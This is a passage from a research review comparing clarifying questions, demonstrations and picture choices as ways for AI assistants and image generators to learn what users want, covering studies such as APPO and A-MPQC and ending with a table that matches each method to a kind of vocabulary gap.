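| Video and speech | 59.4 |
| Video, gaze and speech | 62.2 |
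| Video, gaze and speech, with clarifying questions and answers | 64.2 |
| Video, gaze and speech, with a summary | 66.5 |

GPT-4o asked clarifying questions to get more detail about the demonstrator's preferences. The questions raised the score by 2.0 points when added to the full recording and by 1.6 points when added to a version without speech, and neither gain was statistically significant. The recording itself had added 33 points. GPT-4o's own summary of the demonstration contained nothing new from the user but added more than twice as much as the questions, so some of what the assistant lacked was apparently already in the recording.

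Questions may still be useful when an agent already has an example. The demonstrators talked throughout, so the recording already contained many of the things a question might bring out, such as "Not a big fan of decoration, so no". The study did not test questions without a demonstration. Each score had a standard error of more than two points, so the study could easily have missed a gain of several points. The questions may also have been poor, since M R and colleagues found that an untrained model gained little from asking about pictures and a trained one gained a lot.

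The recordings also show that gaze can replace a missing word. When one shopper said "Ooh, they would probably love these", the version that had only speech took the items for toy fruit, while the version with gaze correctly identified a pear and an apple. But gaze can't supply a reason. Sarch and colleagues give the example of a shopper who picks up a product and says they usually buy it to avoid lactose. Without that remark, an assistant in a different shop might look for the same brand rather than for something lactose-free.

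### Choosing pictures and answering questions

Image generators allow a closer comparison because they can produce new examples in seconds. *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026) presents APPO, which lets people steer a generator by choosing pictures. The user types a simple request, sees nine images and picks the ones closest to what they want. APPO keeps the prompts behind the chosen images, rewrites other prompts to resemble them and tries new variations. It also checks that nothing essential from the original request has been lost.

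Sixteen people used APPO and three alternatives. The first alternative was PromptCharm, the tool for editing prompts and browsing style keywords. The second let participants choose images and write feedback on them. The third asked clarifying questions before showing any images, then let participants choose images, edit the prompts and answer more questions. Participants used each method twice, once to reproduce a given picture and once to create a picture they had in mind.

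According to the paper's introduction, people using APPO reached a satisfactory image in fewer rounds and less time than with PromptCharm or written feedback. They also reported less mental effort. The introduction doesn't include the same claim about clarifying questions, so the result is better evidence that choosing images works better than writing than that examples work better than questions. The comparison with questions is also uneven, because the nine images in the question condition came from paraphrases of a single prompt, while APPO was designed to vary its prompts.

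APPO hid all its prompts from participants during the study, so someone could get exactly the picture they wanted and still lack the words to ask for it next time.

*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods by asking questions that people answer by choosing pictures. In the paper's example, Sarah wants an app icon for her hiking club but has no experience writing prompts. The system asks what the main visual element should be and shows her pictures of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. She picks the mountains, but could choose "Other" if nothing fit. The system adds her choice to a written list of requirements, which she can edit, and selects the next question to reduce its remaining uncertainty as much as possible.

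In a test of this approach, 128 crowdworkers chose their own tasks. They rated the match between the images and their intentions 19.8 percent higher than when they wrote prompts themselves, with no increase in workload. The process also helped some of them discover preferences they could not put into words at first.

This design suits a user who knows neither the distinction they need to make nor the word for it. Sarah learns from the question that there is a choice, the pictures let her answer without knowing any terms, and the list shows her how the system describes what she picked. But the comparison was with writing prompts, so it can't separate the benefit of the questions from that of the pictures. *Axes-and-Tags* (Gupta, Sarukkai and Fatahalian, 2025) proposes a similar tool, which finds the ways a set of designs could vary and takes the user through them one at a time.

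Other work varies only the form of the question. *Agentic Model Predictive Questioning Control in Visual Design* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes A-MPQC, a system that plans several questions ahead and revises the plan after each answer. It favours questions that take little effort to answer, such as yes-or-no questions. In tests on web pages and advertising banners, it produced designs closer to the intended ones, with less estimated effort, than systems that asked only multiple-choice or only open questions.

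However, a language model produced both the answers and the effort estimates, so the result doesn't show that a café owner would find the conversation easy.

### What one answer is worth

These studies measured different things, but a few common measures allow a rough comparison of the methods. One is how much information an answer carries. A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, a choice among four pictures at most 2 bits, and a choice among nine pictures at most about 3.17 bits. An open answer has no fixed limit.

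The number of options matters more here than whether they are words or pictures. The shop owner's choice between the three readings of "lock" provides the same 1.30 bits whether the agent describes them in plain words or shows him pictures. A choice between pictures can also be harder to interpret, because nine images may differ in colour, style and layout at once, and APPO has to work out which of these the user liked. When Sarah picks the mountains, however, the system knows her answer is about the main element.

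Wrong answers reduce the information quickly. For a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely, and equally likely to be wrong:

information per answer = 1 − entropy of the error rate

Zou, Kanoulas and Liu's shoppers got about 19 percent of their definite answers wrong. At that error rate, an answer carries 0.30 bits of information, instead of the 1 bit it would carry without errors. Barnaby and colleagues' students mislabelled 36 percent of their examples. A yes-or-no label with that error rate would carry only 0.06 bits, so it would take about five such labels to match one of the shoppers' answers.

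The two rates come from different tasks, so they don't show that labelling is generally less accurate than answering questions. Students in Barnaby and colleagues' study did better with questions in words, but programmers in Fakhoury and colleagues' study made more mistakes on one test when they had to supply the output than when they only had to judge it.

Effort is the hardest measure to compare. The shoppers typically took about 5 seconds to answer a question, while Peng and colleagues' participants took 15 to 23 seconds to choose between two phone screens. But users who look at two screens also learn something about what is available, which they don't learn by quickly answering "yes". Li, Tamkin and colleagues found that judging examples and answering yes-or-no questions were both easier than writing a paragraph, so avoiding writing may reduce effort more than using one of these methods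 instead of the other.

Examples only cover what the user can judge by looking, while questions can also ask about the reason for a choice or what will happen to the result next month. Sometimes the order matters more than the choice of method. The question has to come first for the café owner. The student's case starts with the photograph, because an agent can't ask a good question about indents until it has some idea of the layout.

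### Matching the method to the gap

A fair test would first find out which terms each participant knew, then give people with the same gap either questions or examples. No one seems to have run this test yet, so the table relies partly on inference. The table divides two of the gaps further because the best method also depends on how complex the intent is and whether the user can see the difference.

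| Form of gap | Method the evidence favours | What this rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched word | A choice between the results that each meaning would produce, described in plain words or shown | Experiment for programmers, who judged test results in TiCoder; inference for other users |
| Missing word, where one sample shows what the user wants | Examples that the user supplies or chooses | Experiment for images and writing style, mostly in comparison with typing instructions; inference that examples beat plain questions |
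| Missing word, where the user wants a complex rule | The user's own description, together with examples that test it | Inference from Sumers and colleagues, who tested language and demonstration separately |
| Missing distinction that the user can see in the result | A question that points out the choice, with pictures as answers | Experiment for images, by Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, in comparison with writing prompts; inference that the combination beats either part alone |
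| Missing distinction that the user cannot see in the result | A plain question about what the result is for, after which the agent makes the technical choice | Inference from how librarians work and from the limits of examples |
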